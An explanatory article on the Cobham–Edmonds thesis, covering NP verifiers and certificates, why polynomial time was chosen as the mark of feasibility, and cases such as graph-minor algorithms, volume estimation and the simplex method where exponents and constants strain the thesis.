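# The Cobham–Edmonds thesis and whether polynomial time models feasible checking

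## What does the Cobham–Edmonds thesis say, and what is a polynomial-time verifier?

The Cobham–Edmonds thesis is the claim that a problem can feasibly be solved if and only if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. It belongs to computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems, and is named after Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds, who each published a version in 1965. Nobody could prove the thesis as it stands, because "feasible" is an everyday word for what an actual agent can do with the time, memory and attention it has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* compares it with Church's thesis, which also ties an informal notion (what a rule-governed procedure can compute at all) to a mathematical definition. The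 entry rates the Cobham–Edmonds thesis as less well established.

Polynomial time is also a standard for checking. The class NP contains the yes/no problems whose yes-answers a polynomial-time procedure can confirm, given the right evidence. The thesis is easily confused with the separate question of whether such a procedure resembles the checking that a person or machine can actually do.

### Problems, steps and polynomial time

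In this theory, a problem is a general question with infinitely many cases. One example is "Can the vertices of a graph be coloured with three colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour?", where a graph is a set of points (vertices) with lines (edges) joining some pairs of them. The same question about one particular graph is an instance of the problem. Most of the theory deals with yes/no questions like this, called decision problems.

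The size of an instance, n, is roughly the length of its description. For graphs, people often count vertices or edges instead, which makes little difference here. For numbers, the choice between length and value matters a great deal, because sixty binary digits can denote a number larger than the age of the universe in seconds. Euclid's method for deciding whether two numbers of that length share a factor needs fewer than 100 divisions, since the number of divisions grows with the number of digits. Trial division, which looks for the factors of a number by testing every smaller number in turn, needs about 10^18 divisions in its plainest form. That count is proportional to the number's value but exponential in its length, which is the measure the theory uses.

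A step is one elementary operation. Arora and Barak (2006), in *The computational model*, a draft textbook chapter, list the operations: read a symbol of the input, read or write a symbol on a scratch pad, choose the next operation based on the symbols just read, or stop and give the answer. The running time on an input is the number of steps. Running times can differ widely among inputs of the same size, so complexity theorists usually use the worst case, the longest running time over all inputs of size n. A bound on the worst case holds for every input of that size, but it can be far above the typical running time when slow inputs are rare.

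Computer scientists then discard most of the detail in that function of n. A function f(n) is O(g(n)) if some constant c makes f(n) ≤ c·g(n) for every sufficiently large n. An algorithm that takes 7n² + 50n + 900 steps is O(n²) because, with c = 8, the inequality holds from n = 65 onwards. The notation leaves out constant factors and the number of steps on small inputs, both of which matter later.

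An algorithm runs in polynomial time if there are constants c and k, the same for all inputs, such that it takes at most c·n^k steps on any input of size n. P is the class of yes/no problems solvable in polynomial time.

### Certificates and verifiers

For many problems nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm, although a proposed solution is easy to test. NP captures this asymmetry. A problem belongs to NP if there is a verifier V, a procedure that reads an instance x together with an extra string w, the certificate, and either accepts or rejects. It must meet these conditions:

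- if the answer for x is yes, V accepts x with at least one certificate w;
- if the answer for x is no, V rejects x with every w;
- V(x, w) stops within c·n^k steps, where n is the length of x alone.

The last condition also limits how much of the certificate w the verifier can use. A verifier reads at most one symbol per step, so it never reads past the first c·n^k symbols. *The P versus NP Problem*, Cook's problem description for the Clay Mathematics Institute, defines the same class with an explicit polynomial bound on the certificate's length. Some such bound is necessary because, if the verifier could take time polynomial in the length of the certificate, a certificate could be the complete log of an exponentially long search, and checking it would take as long as the search did.

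Suppose somebody claims to have properly coloured a graph with 100 vertices and 300 edges using three colours. The certificate is a list of 100 colours, which fits into 200 bits. For each edge, the verifier looks up the colours of the two ends and rejects if they match. This takes 300 comparisons. A simple machine that must scan the list for every edge needs additional steps for the lookups, but the total stays in the tens of thousands of elementary steps. A graph with n vertices has at most n(n − 1)/2 edges, so the number of comparisons is O(n²).

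Without the certificate, the most naive way to answer the question is to run this verifier on every possible colouring. There are 3^100 colourings, about 5 × 10^47, so a machine that tested a trillion a second would need more than 10^28 years.

An algorithm does not have to check every one of those candidates to solve the problem. If the graph is connected, it can colour the vertices in an order in which each new vertex touches one that already has a colour. This leaves at most two choices at every vertex after the first, and so at most 3 × 2^99 colourings, or around 2 × 10^30. That is fewer by a factor of more than 10^17, and practical programs rule out many more. Nobody has found an algorithm that runs in polynomial time on all graphs. Three-colouring is one of the many problems that Cook lists as NP-complete, which means that it is in NP and that every other problem in NP can be translated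 into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for three-colouring would therefore give one for every problem in NP.

Every problem in P is also in NP, because a verifier can ignore the certificate and solve the instance itself. It is not known whether every problem in NP is also in P, which would mean P = NP. The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* described the question as unsolved on 28 November 2026. Late in 2026, Anthropic published a claimed proof of Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, and credited the proof to an internal model. According to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, the paper does not claim to settle P versus NP. The proof had passed automated checks, but Anthropic stated in its documentation that no human mathematician had checked it.

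The definition of NP guarantees certificates only for yes-answers. If a graph has no proper three-colouring, the verifier rejects every colouring it is given, but rejecting one colouring does not rule out the others. Sometimes there is a short proof that no three-colouring exists, such as four vertices that are all joined to one another and therefore need four colours. But a graph can need four colours without containing four such vertices. For example, a ring of five vertices needs three colours, and a sixth vertex joined to all of them needs a fourth. Nobody knows a kind of short certificate that covers every graph that cannot be three-coloured, and Cook reports the general opinion that none exists for the no-answers of any NP-complete problem.

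When factoring is posed as the question of whether a number b has a divisor greater than 1 and smaller than a, both yes and no answers have certificates. A divisor in that range certifies a yes. The complete list of b's prime factors certifies a no, since anyone can check that their product is b, that each is prime, and that the smallest is not below a.

### From 1953 to 1965

In the 1930s, logicians showed that no program can solve certain problems, however long it runs. Moore recounts in *Easy vs. Hard* that after the Second World War, the question became whether a computer could solve a problem in a reasonable amount of time. Cook credits John von Neumann with distinguishing polynomial-time from exponential-time algorithms as early as 1953.

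Cobham presented "The Intrinsic Computational Difficulty of Functions" at a congress on logic and the philosophy of science in Jerusalem in 1964, and the proceedings appeared in 1965. He began by asking whether multiplication is harder than addition, and wanted an answer that did not depend on a particular method or machine. He singled out the functions computable in time polynomial in the length of the numbers involved. He thought this class was natural mainly because different types of computing machine all seemed to lead to it.

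Edmonds came to the idea through the problem of finding the largest matching in a graph, where a matching is a set of edges no two of which share a vertex. Trying all the possibilities works but takes exponential time. His 1965 paper *Paths, Trees, and Flowers* gave an algorithm whose running time he bounded by the order of n⁴ for n vertices. Because a finite method was already obvious, he included a section headed "Digression" to explain why his algorithm deserved to count as a mathematical result. There he measured an algorithm's running time at size N by its worst case, distinguished "algebraic" (polynomial) from exponential growth, and proposed calling algebraic algorithms "good". He said that he would not supply the formal machinery.

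In the same digression, Edmonds warned that it would be "unfortunate for any rigid criterion to inhibit the practical development of algorithms". One of his examples was the simplex method, the standard procedure for linear programming, whose worst-case behaviour was then an open question. He also called his measure rough in practice, partly because there is a limit to the size of the problems anyone will ever consider.

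Cobham's caution is milder than Edmonds's explicit plea against rigidity. *Favorite Theorems* (2005), a post on the blog *Computational Complexity*, presents both men as warning against equating efficiency with polynomial time, and reprints the relevant passage from Cobham. In it, Cobham compares his problem with the older one of defining what is computable at all, and adds that "the physical aspects of the computation process are here of predominant concern". This is a reason to expect that a purely mathematical definition might miss something.

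### The two claims inside the thesis

The thesis is usually stated as an "if and only if", so it makes two claims, that every problem in P is feasible and that every feasible problem is in P. Either claim could be false while the other is true. Cook restricts both to "natural" problems, which rules out artificial counterexamples, and he admits that "natural" and "feasible" would themselves need explaining.

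Large exponents and large constants count against the claim that every problem in P is feasible. An algorithm that needs n^100 steps is polynomial, but, as Cook notes, no computer could run it even at n = 10. Some algorithms that follow from Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour's work on graphs take only O(n³) time, but with a constant so large that nobody can use them.

The claim that every feasible problem is in P is open to different objections. Some exponential functions grow very slowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of 2^(0.000001n), which at n = 30 million is about a billion steps, while n² is 900 trillion. Other problems have no known polynomial-time algorithm, but their practical instances are mostly easy. The best-known example is satisfiability, which asks whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. Whether it counts against the thesis depends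 on whether "feasible" describes the problem as a whole or the instances people need to solve.

Randomised and quantum algorithms also bear on this claim. Peter Shor's quantum algorithm factors numbers in polynomial time, and no known classical algorithm does. Shor's algorithm would be a counterexample if no classical polynomial-time method existed and engineers built a quantum computer large enough to run it on long numbers.

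Strictly speaking, approximation doesn't challenge either claim, though people often add it to these objections. Suppose a planner wants the smallest set of vertices that meets every edge of a graph, but settles for a set at most twice that size. A simple polynomial-time algorithm finds one. The planner has then solved a different, easier problem, which the thesis correctly classifies as feasible.

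A more basic difficulty is that the definition of P concerns infinitely many instances and constrains no finite collection of them. Three-colouring restricted to graphs with at most 100 vertices is trivially in P, because there are finitely many such graphs and an algorithm could in principle look up each answer in a table. Nobody could ever write out that table. Any conclusion about graphs of a given size therefore requires knowing the actual exponent and constant in the running time, not just that the problem is in P.

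### From solving to checking

Cobham and Edmonds are remembered for the thesis that feasible solving means solving in polynomial time. Extending this to checking requires the further claim that a polynomial-time verifier is a feasible checker. Writers usually take this step without comment. The News International, for example, explains P versus NP as the question of whether every problem whose solution can be verified "quickly" can also be solved quickly, using the same word for verifying and solving.

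Edmonds took an early version of the step himself. In another 1965 paper, *Minimum Partition of a Matroid Into Independent Subsets*, he considered how to divide the columns of a matrix into as few groups as possible, so that no column is a combination of others in its group. He asked for what he called a good characterisation, and tested it by the "principle of the absolute supervisor". An assistant searches for the best division and some accompanying information, which may take enormous labour. The supervisor must then be able to verify "with ease", and with mathematical certainty, that no smaller number of groups is possible.

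Edmonds's theorem shows what the information can be. Suppose seven of the columns lie in a common plane, so that no more than two of them can belong to the same group. Three groups can then hold at most six of the seven, so at least four groups are needed. Edmonds proved that whenever a given number of groups is too small, this kind of count shows it for some set of columns. The supervisor therefore receives proof that the division works and that no division uses fewer groups. Membership in NP would guarantee only that a division into a given number of groups can be checked when one exists.

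A verifier may not check a certificate "with ease", because it is itself a polynomial-time algorithm, and large exponents and constants can make checking infeasible, just as they can for solving. The certificate may also be long. For an input of size 10,000, a certificate of length n³ has 10^12 symbols, and at twenty symbols a second, a person would need about 1,600 years to read it. The definition also assumes that the checker carries out every step correctly, which is a fair idealisation of a computer but much less obviously a fair one of a human supervisor.

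Checking with a polynomial-time verifier also assumes that somebody can write the verifier down. This is possible for formal proofs because the rules of inference are explicit. Cook applies the same idea to aeroplane wings, physical theories and music, where a practical method for solving NP-complete problems would help to find good results only to the extent that an efficient algorithm for recognising them exists. A listener may recognise a good piece of music without being able to write such an algorithm.

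## Why was polynomial time chosen as the mark of feasibility?

Any fixed limit on the number of steps in a feasible computation would be arbitrary. If the limit were 10^15, a computation of 10^15 + 1 steps would count as infeasible, but one extra step makes a computation no harder in practice, however many steps it already has. This is a sorites paradox, named after the heap of sand that seems to remain a heap whenever somebody removes one grain. Gorbow and Linnebo (2026), in *Feasible constructivism*, avoid the paradox by letting the limit grow with the size of the input. They study what mathematicians can construct or verify in practice, and they prefer polynomial time partly because a fixed limit would depend on "parochial facts" about what kind of creatures we are.

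Letting the time limit grow with the input avoids an arbitrary cutoff, but it doesn't determine whether a particular proof can be checked in a week. That depends on local facts, such as the checker's speed. A growing limit also doesn't have to be polynomial, since n^(log n) and 2^n grow with the input too.

### Different machines, same class

The agreement between machines that impressed Cobham can be proved by simulating one machine on another. The usual reference machine is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936 as a model of a person calculating with pen and paper. It has a finite list of rules and a tape divided into cells. In each step, its head reads one cell, writes a symbol and moves at most one cell left or right. Some versions have several tapes, each with its own head, and can do many tasks faster.

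A one-tape machine can imitate a three-tape machine. It uses a larger alphabet, so that each cell holds the contents of one cell from each of the three tapes, along with marks for the head positions. To imitate one step, it sweeps across the used stretch of tape to find the marks, then sweeps back to make the changes. If the three-tape machine runs for T steps, its heads stay within T cells of where they started, so each sweep takes on the order of T steps and the whole imitation takes O(T²) steps.

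Sometimes this slowdown is unavoidable. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (Ladha, Luo and Tian, 2026) gives the example of deciding whether a word reads the same forwards and backwards. A two-tape machine can do this in O(n) steps by copying the word and comparing it with the copy in reverse, but every one-tape machine needs on the order of n² steps. The number of tapes therefore affects which problems take linear time, but not which problems are in P, because the square of n^k is n^(2k), which is still polynomial. P is also the same for the random-access machine, a model of an ordinary computer that can fetch any memory cell in one step. A Turing machine with several tapes can simulate T of its steps in O(T³). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general claim, called the Invariance Thesis, that "reasonable" machines can simulate one another with a polynomial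 slowdown and a constant-factor increase in memory.

The claim that all reasonable machines agree about P depends on what "reasonable" means. A machine that could multiply numbers of any length in one step could start from 2, square it n times, and produce a number with more than 2^n binary digits in n steps. Theorists exclude such machines because real computers take longer to multiply longer numbers. But as Ladha and colleagues point out, the working definition of a reasonable machine is one that a Turing machine can simulate with a polynomial slowdown, and under that definition all reasonable machines trivially agree about P. The evidence comes instead from models such as the random-access machine, which people designed for other reasons and which turned out to meet the definition.

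Machine independence also holds for classes much larger than P. The problems solvable in 2^(n^k) steps for some k are the same on all these machines, since squaring 2^(n^k) gives 2^(2n^k), which is less than 2^(n^(k+1)) for n greater than 2. P is special because it is the smallest such class that contains every problem solvable in linear time. If a class contains the linear-time problems and stays the same when running times are squared, it must also contain the problems solvable in n², n⁴, n⁸ steps and so on, which together make up P.

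### Building procedures out of procedures

Programmers build long procedures out of short ones, so it is convenient if combining two efficient procedures produces one that also counts as efficient. Suppose that f takes at most n² steps on inputs of size n, and g takes at most n³. A program runs f and passes the output to g. Since f writes at most one symbol per step, its output has at most n² symbols, and g needs at most (n²)³ = n⁶ steps. The total is at most n² + n⁶. If the program instead calls g at each of f's n² steps, always on an input of size n, the calls take at most n² · n³ = n⁵ steps. Both bounds are polynomial, but they exceed n³, so if the limit for efficiency were n³, f and g would count as efficient but the combined program might not.

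It is less clear that combining two feasible procedures always gives a feasible one. A chain of ten procedures, each of which takes n² steps on its own input and passes its output to the next, has a bound of n^1024. Real programs rarely come near this, because their intermediate results are usually short. Still, the principle leads to another sorites, in which procedures are added one at a time instead of grains of sand. It also fails for anyone with a fixed amount of time. A person with a free hour can do an hour-long check once, but not for each of a thousand items.

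Combining polynomial-time procedures is guaranteed to give another polynomial-time procedure only if the number combined stays fixed as the input grows. Writing a string twice in a row takes linear time, but a program that starts with n symbols and doubles the result n times produces n · 2^n symbols. Cobham had to rule out this kind of growth when he described the polynomial-time functions without mentioning machines.

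### Definitions that mention no machine

Cobham's description is a recipe for building functions on the whole numbers. In its modern form, the starting functions are zero, the functions that pick out one of their arguments, the two operations that append a binary digit to x (giving 2x or 2x + 1), and the "smash" function x # y = 2^(|x|·|y|), where |x| is the number of binary digits in x. New functions come from composing old ones and from a rule called bounded recursion on notation. The rule defines f from functions g, h₀, h₁ and j that are already in the class:

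- f(0, y) = g(y);
- f(2x + i, y) = hᵢ(x, y, f(x, y)), where i is 0 or 1 and 2x + i is not 0;
- f(x, y) must never exceed j(x, y).

The recursion removes one binary digit at a time, so computing f at x = 1,000,000 takes 20 rounds. Ordinary recursion, which counts down by one, would take a million. The last condition stops the result from doubling in length each round. A function built this way therefore needs only a polynomial number of rounds on numbers of polynomial length.

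Conversely, the rule can produce every polynomial-time function. The number x # x has |x|² + 1 binary digits, and a recursion over those digits can simulate one Turing machine step per digit. Applying the smash function repeatedly increases the number of digits to any higher power of |x| needed.

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) raises the objection that the smash function and the size condition bring polynomial time in "through the back door". According to *A Formalization of Polytime Functions* (2011), which encodes Cobham's class in the proof-checking program Coq, the definition also has the practical drawback of not being fully syntactic, because someone has to prove the size bound for each recursion.

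Stephen Bellantoni and Cook removed both devices in 1992. They divided each function's arguments into "normal" and "safe" ones, let recursion run only over normal arguments, and allowed the result of a recursion to go only into safe positions. A computed value can then serve as data but cannot determine how long another recursion runs. This yields the polynomial-time functions without any explicit size bound.

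Logicians arrive at P by another route. First-order logic can express that some or all vertices of a graph have a property, but it cannot express that a path, however long, joins two given vertices. Adding a least fixed-point operator makes this possible. The operator starts with an empty set or relation and keeps adding whatever meets a given condition until nothing changes. To find the vertices reachable from a given vertex, for example, it adds that vertex, then its neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on. Neil Immerman and Moshe Vardi showed in 1982 that, on finite structures whose elements come in a fixed order, first-order logic with this operator expresses exactly the properties in P. The number of steps is polynomial because a relation among k elements of a structure with n elements has at most n^k entries, so it can grow at most n^k times.

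This agreement is good evidence that P is a natural class. If P were an accident of how Turing machines work, definitions based on restricted recursion or on the expressive power of a logic would probably not yield the same class. Logicians found a similar agreement persuasive in the 1930s, when several definitions of computability turned out to be equivalent.

But a class can be natural without being feasible. In 1974 Ronald Fagin gave NP a logical definition at least as neat as those of P, using formulas that begin by asserting that certain sets or relations exist, such as three sets of vertices that form a proper colouring. Nobody infers from this that every problem in NP can feasibly be solved. The definitions of P also don't limit the exponent. For example, a fixed-point formula can build up a relation among fifty elements, which allows up to n^50 rounds.

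### Growth rates and actual exponents

The most familiar argument for polynomial time compares growth rates. The table lists how long algorithms with four different running times take on a computer that performs 10^9 steps a second.

| Steps | n = 10 | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n | 10 nanoseconds | 50 nanoseconds | 100 nanoseconds | 1 microsecond |
| n² | 100 nanoseconds | 2.5 microseconds | 10 microseconds | 1 millisecond |
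| n³ | 1 microsecond | 125 microseconds | 1 millisecond | 1 second |
| 2^n | 1 microsecond | 13 days | 4 × 10^13 years | 3 × 10^284 years |

Faster hardware does little to help the algorithm in the last row. On a computer a thousand times as fast, the n³ algorithm can handle inputs ten times as long in the same time, but the 2^n algorithm can handle inputs only about ten symbols longer.

However, much of the table's persuasiveness depends on which functions it compares. If it used n^100 and 2^(0.000001n) instead of n³ and 2^n, the table would show the polynomial algorithm to be far slower. The comparison supports the thesis only if most polynomial algorithms for problems people care about have small exponents.

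Ladha and colleagues argue that they do, and that large exponents tend to fall once somebody has found a polynomial algorithm. One of their examples is linear programming, which means optimising a quantity under linear constraints. The simplex method of 1947 takes exponential time in the worst case. Leonid Khachiyan's ellipsoid method, published around 1980, takes O(n⁴L), where L is the number of bits in the input. Narendra Karmarkar reduced this to O(n^3.5·L) in 1984, and the exponent of n is now about 2.38. For factoring polynomials, the bound fell from n⁸ in 1982 to n⁶ in 1984 and has since reached about n³.

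Faster algorithms were also found for Edmonds's matching problem. His algorithm takes on the order of V²E steps for a graph with V vertices and E edges, while a method from 1980 takes on the order of E√V. For a graph with 10,000 vertices and a million edges, ignoring constant factors, this reduces the number of steps from 10^14 to 10^8.

For any exponent, some problem in P requires a larger one, but the proof uses problems constructed for that purpose. Natural problems with huge exponents are rare. Ladha and colleagues describe this pattern as a social phenomenon rather than a theorem. That weakens the argument for polynomial time as the mark of feasibility, because the well-known problems are not representative of P. Researchers work hardest on problems that people want to solve, and an algorithm that takes n^20 steps may attract little attention.

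Linear programming also shows that a polynomial bound can be a poor guide to which algorithm to use. The thesis correctly classifies the problem as feasible, but the ellipsoid method, which has the better worst-case bound, is slower in practice than the simplex method. The ellipsoid method's exponent was too large for practical work, while the simplex method usually finishes far sooner than its worst case.

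### An explication or a convenience?

All these arguments make P a plausible candidate, but Ladha and colleagues ask whether feasibility has to mean polynomial time. They treat the thesis as an explication, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's term for replacing a vague everyday concept with an exact one that serves a similar purpose and is useful in theoretical work. An explication may have to choose among several everyday uses. For instance, computing the nth Fibonacci number seems feasible because it takes only repeated addition, but it is infeasible by the standard of polynomial time in the length of the input. When n is 1,000,000,000, the input has thirty binary digits and the output has almost 700 million.

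Their model of a successful explication is Church's thesis about what can be computed at all, also known as the Church–Turing thesis. It is supported both by the agreement among definitions of computability and by Turing's analysis of what a person calculating on paper can do. Turing argued that such a person distinguishes only finitely many symbols, has finitely many states of mind, and reads and changes only a small area at a time. A Turing machine can reproduce anything done under these limits.

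Ladha and colleagues repeat the analysis for a person with a feasible amount of paper and time. The result is a Turing machine with a feasible time limit, but the analysis doesn't show that the limit is polynomial. A parallel argument about physical machines, adapted from Robin Gandy, has the same gap. To complete it, they have to assume that if f(n) steps are feasible, so are f(n)² steps. They conclude that P may be the right explication of feasibility, but that no argument of this kind shows that it must be.

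They also think that better analysis alone cannot close the gap. Their main example is randomness. Many practical algorithms toss coins and accept a small chance of error, and nobody has proved that every problem such algorithms solve in polynomial time also belongs to P. Someone who counts coin-tossing as feasible and identifies feasibility with P is therefore committed to an unproved mathematical claim. The argument is weaker against someone who wants to explicate feasibility only for procedures without randomness, because one can define two concepts exactly without knowing whether they coincide.

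On a more modest view, P is a convenient idealisation. Several of Aaronson's reasons for using it fit this view. He starts with its theoretical convenience, says that theorists became comfortable with it because it matched practice so often, and treats the reason for that match as an open question. P serves well on either view for studying which problems have methods fundamentally better than exhaustive search. The modest view is safer for predicting whether a particular checker will finish. The polynomial limit came from the wish for a class that stays the same when the machine changes or procedures are combined, not from what people or machines can do.

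That stability requires theorists to ignore some detail, because they have to treat T steps and T² steps as equivalent. Suppose a program needs five milliseconds per step and has to check a record with 720,000 entries. If the check takes one step per entry, it finishes in an hour. If the program has to compare every entry with every other, which takes n² steps for n entries, it needs 720,000 hours, or about 82 years. Both checks run in polynomial time, and either program would qualify as a verifier under the definition of NP.

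## When do exponents, constants and input sizes defeat the thesis?

An algorithm that takes n^10 steps runs in polynomial time, while one that takes 2^(n/100) steps runs in exponential time. Yet on an input of size 1,000, the polynomial algorithm takes 10^30 steps and the exponential one takes 2^10, or 1,024. At 10^9 steps a second, the polynomial algorithm would run for about 3 × 10^13 years and the exponential one for about a microsecond.

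The polynomial algorithm eventually becomes faster. The two functions are equal when n = 1,000 · log₂ n, which happens just above n = 1 and again near n = 13,700. The second value is their crossover size, the input size above which the asymptotically faster algorithm takes fewer steps. At that size both algorithms need about 2^137 steps, which would take more than 5 × 10^15 years even on a computer that performed 10^18 steps a second.

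Suppose a computation is limited to 10^18 steps, which would take about 32 years at 10^9 steps a second. The polynomial algorithm can then handle inputs up to size 63, and the exponential one inputs up to size 5,979. For input sizes from 2 to 63, the exponential algorithm finishes sooner.

A large constant can also make a polynomial-time algorithm infeasible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a running time of 2^1000 · n, which is linear but exceeds 2^n until n reaches about 1,010. At n = 50, 2^n has 16 digits, while 2^1000 · n has more than 300.

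These running times are invented, and Cook's version of the thesis covers only natural problems, so a serious objection has to come from problems that people already cared about.

### Graph minors

Some algorithms with excellent asymptotic running times never get used, typically because they beat simpler methods only on inputs larger than any that occur in practice. Richard Lipton (2010) introduced the term "galactic algorithm" for them in *Galactic Algorithms* and credited the name to Ken Regan. He didn't mean it as a criticism, since such an algorithm may contain a reusable technique or disprove a conjecture that no method could be so fast. Whether an algorithm is galactic also depends on hardware and programming. In the comments on Lipton's post, estimates of the crossover size for one fast matrix multiplication method ranged from a few dozen rows to more than a thousand.

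One of Lipton's examples is Robertson and Seymour's work on graph minors, which Cook also cites as a potential source of counterexamples to the thesis. A graph H is a minor of a graph G if G can be turned into H by deleting vertices, deleting edges and contracting edges. Contracting an edge merges its two ends into one vertex. A family of graphs is minor-closed if every minor of a member is also a member. Planar graphs, which can be drawn on paper without crossing edges, form such a family because deleting or contracting an edge never creates a crossing.

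Robertson and Seymour proved that every minor-closed family of graphs has a finite list of forbidden minors. A graph belongs to the family exactly when it contains none of them. The list for planar graphs has two entries. One is five vertices, each joined to all the others. The other is two groups of three vertices, with each vertex joined to every vertex in the other group. Robertson and Seymour also gave an algorithm that, for any fixed graph H, tests whether a graph with n vertices contains H as a minor in O(n³) steps. Testing for each forbidden minor decides membership, so every minor-closed family is in P.

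The proof that the list is finite gives no general way to find it. A problem can therefore count as feasible under the thesis before anyone can write the program.

Even when the list is known, the constants are a problem. The algorithm repeatedly finds and deletes an irrelevant vertex, one whose removal does not change the answer. It stops when the graph's treewidth, a measure of how far the graph is from being a tree, falls below a threshold that depends on H. It then solves what remains by dynamic programming, which builds up the answer from small pieces of the graph. This stage takes time exponential in the threshold, and the threshold given by Robertson and Seymour's proofs was enormous.

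Cavallaro, Gorsky and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Bounds for the k-Disjoint Paths Problem*, recall David Johnson's 1987 description of these constants. Johnson wrote that, for any graph that fits into the known universe, one would rather have an algorithm that takes n^70 steps than one that takes constant time with one of Robertson and Seymour's constants. His estimate of one such constant leads to a tower of twos (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on) whose height is itself given by a stack of exponentials. A tower of only five twos is a number with 19,729 digits.

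The exponent has since fallen from 3 to nearly 1. Robertson and Seymour's algorithm takes about n² steps to find each irrelevant vertex and may have to find n of them, which gives n³. In 2012, Ken-ichi Kawarabayashi, Yusuke Kobayashi and Bruce Reed cut the search for each vertex to linear time, which brought the total down to n². Korhonen, Pilipczuk and Stamoulis (2024), in *Minor Containment and Disjoint Paths in almost-linear time*, reached n^(1+o(1)), where the exponent approaches 1 as n grows. They still delete the vertices one at a time, but use a data structure that tracks the changing graph to find the next one without rereading the whole graph. On a graph with a million vertices, going from n³ to n would save a factor of 10^12. That saving is negligible beside a tower of twos, and the new bound still hides a factor that depends on H.

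Work on the hidden factor is more recent. *Polynomial Bounds for the Graph Minor Structure Theorem* (2025) improved the bounds in the theorem that describes the structure of graphs without a given minor, a main tool in this area. In May 2026, Cavallaro and colleagues published a bound of 2^(2^poly(|H|)) · n² for testing whether a graph contains H, where |H| is the number of vertices of H and "poly" stands for some polynomial. They know of no earlier explicit running time for the problem. They think their result does much to end these algorithms' reputation as galactic.

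This seems too generous for the general algorithm. The bound doesn't specify the polynomial, but even if it were only |H|², the factor for a five-vertex H would be 2^(2^25), a number with about ten million digits. Cavallaro and colleagues also prove that the threshold has to grow exponentially, so a much better bound would require a method that avoids this kind of dynamic programming. Particular families can be far easier to test. Planarity, for example, has a fast test that doesn't search for the two forbidden minors in this way.

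### Estimating volume

In volume estimation, the exponent was the obstacle to a practical algorithm. The input is a convex body in n dimensions, a solid without dents or holes, and the algorithm can learn about it only by asking whether a given point lies inside. No deterministic algorithm can approximate the volume well in polynomial time using these tests. Around 1990, Martin Dyer, Alan Frieze and Ravi Kannan found a randomised algorithm that can.

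Their algorithm starts with a ball inside the body, whose volume is easy to calculate. It enlarges the ball in stages and considers the part of the body inside each enlarged ball. The radius grows by a factor of 2^(1/n) each time, so the volume of this part at most doubles from one stage to the next. To estimate the ratio of each region's volume to the previous one's, the algorithm draws random points from the larger region and counts how many land in the smaller one. Multiplying the volume of the first ball by these ratios gives an estimate of the body's volume. The points come from a walk that takes small random steps inside the body until its position is almost independent of where it started.

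The original analysis required about n^23 membership tests, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. In ten dimensions that is 10^23 tests, which would take about three million years at 10^9 tests a second. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) calls this running time "truly prohibitive" and traces the exponent's fall to 16, 10, 8, 7, 5 and then 4. *Gaussian Cooling and O\*(n^3) Algorithms for Volume and Gaussian Volume* (Cousins and Vempala, 2014) reduced it to 3 for well-rounded bodies, which are not much longer in some directions than in others. *Near-Optimal Oracle Bounds for Isotropic Rounding* (Liu, Stepin and colleagues, October 2026) showed how to make any convex body well-rounded with about n^3 tests, which extends the cubic bound to all convex bodies. The exponent cannot fall below 2, because a known lower bound requires about n^2 tests.

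A polynomial bound with an exponent of 3 can still have a very large constant. The procedure that Cousins and Vempala state and analyse requires a walk of at least 10^16 · n² · log(1/ν) steps, where ν is a small error tolerance. In ten dimensions, with a permitted error of 10 per cent, this is about 7 × 10^19 steps, which would take more than 2,000 years at 10^9 steps a second. The proof needs a constant that is safe for every body, but the walk probably needs far fewer steps.

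Programs that work in practice depend on this difference. *A Fast and Practical Method to Estimate Volumes of Convex Polytopes* (2014) noted that practical implementations were still lacking despite theoretical progress, and presented a tool that handled polytopes (convex bodies with flat faces) in dozens of dimensions. *Efficient computation of the volume of a polytope in high-dimensions* (2022) reports runs in 100 and 500 dimensions with 10^5 to 10^7 samples. Its test bodies were cubes and simplices, the higher-dimensional relatives of the triangle, whose exact volumes are known. Success on them is good evidence that a program works on similar bodies, but doesn't guarantee that it works on every convex body. The thesis correctly classes volume estimation as feasible if randomised algorithms count, although the program that people can run is not quite the algorithm with the proof.

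### Linear programming and smoothed analysis

The simplex method is fast in practice despite its exponential worst case. The constraints of a linear program cut out a region with flat faces, and if there is a best solution, one can normally be found at a corner. The simplex method moves from corner to neighbouring corner, improving the solution as it goes. In 1972, Victor Klee and George Minty constructed distorted cubes on which the standard version of the method visits every corner. With 50 variables, that is 2^50 corners, or about 10^15. But on the linear programs that companies solve, the number of moves is usually a small multiple of the number of constraints.

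Khachiyan's ellipsoid method never performs that badly, but it rarely does much better than its bound. It encloses the region in an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) and tests the centre. If the centre violates a constraint, that constraint rules out at least half of the ellipsoid, and the method encloses the remaining half in a slightly smaller ellipsoid. The guaranteed reduction in volume shrinks as the number of variables grows. With 1,000 variables, it is about 0.05 per cent a step, so halving the volume can take almost 1,400 steps.

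Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng proposed an explanation for the simplex method's success in 2001, which they called smoothed analysis. It first adds a little random noise to each input, averages the running time over the noise, and only then takes the largest of these averages. In symbols, it measures

max over A of E[T(A + σG)],

where A is the table of numbers that defines the linear program, T is the running time, G is a table of independent random numbers from a normal distribution, E is the average over G, and σ is the amount of noise. With σ = 0 this is the worst case. When σ is very large, the noise drowns out the original input and the measure becomes an average over random inputs.

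Spielman and Teng proved that one version of the simplex method takes time polynomial in the number of variables, the number of constraints and 1/σ, where σ measures the size of random changes to the input. The inputs that make it slow are therefore isolated, and slightly changing every number in one of Klee and Minty's cubes will almost always produce an easy problem. Entries in a linear program that come from measurements or estimates already contain some noise.

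This may not be the whole explanation. Most coefficients in a large linear program are exactly zero, for instance because a factory doesn't use a certain material, and the theorem assumes noise in those coefficients too. The version of the method in the proof also differs from the versions in commercial software. The exponents in the first bound ran into the dozens, so the bound guaranteed very little at realistic sizes, although later proofs reduced them considerably.

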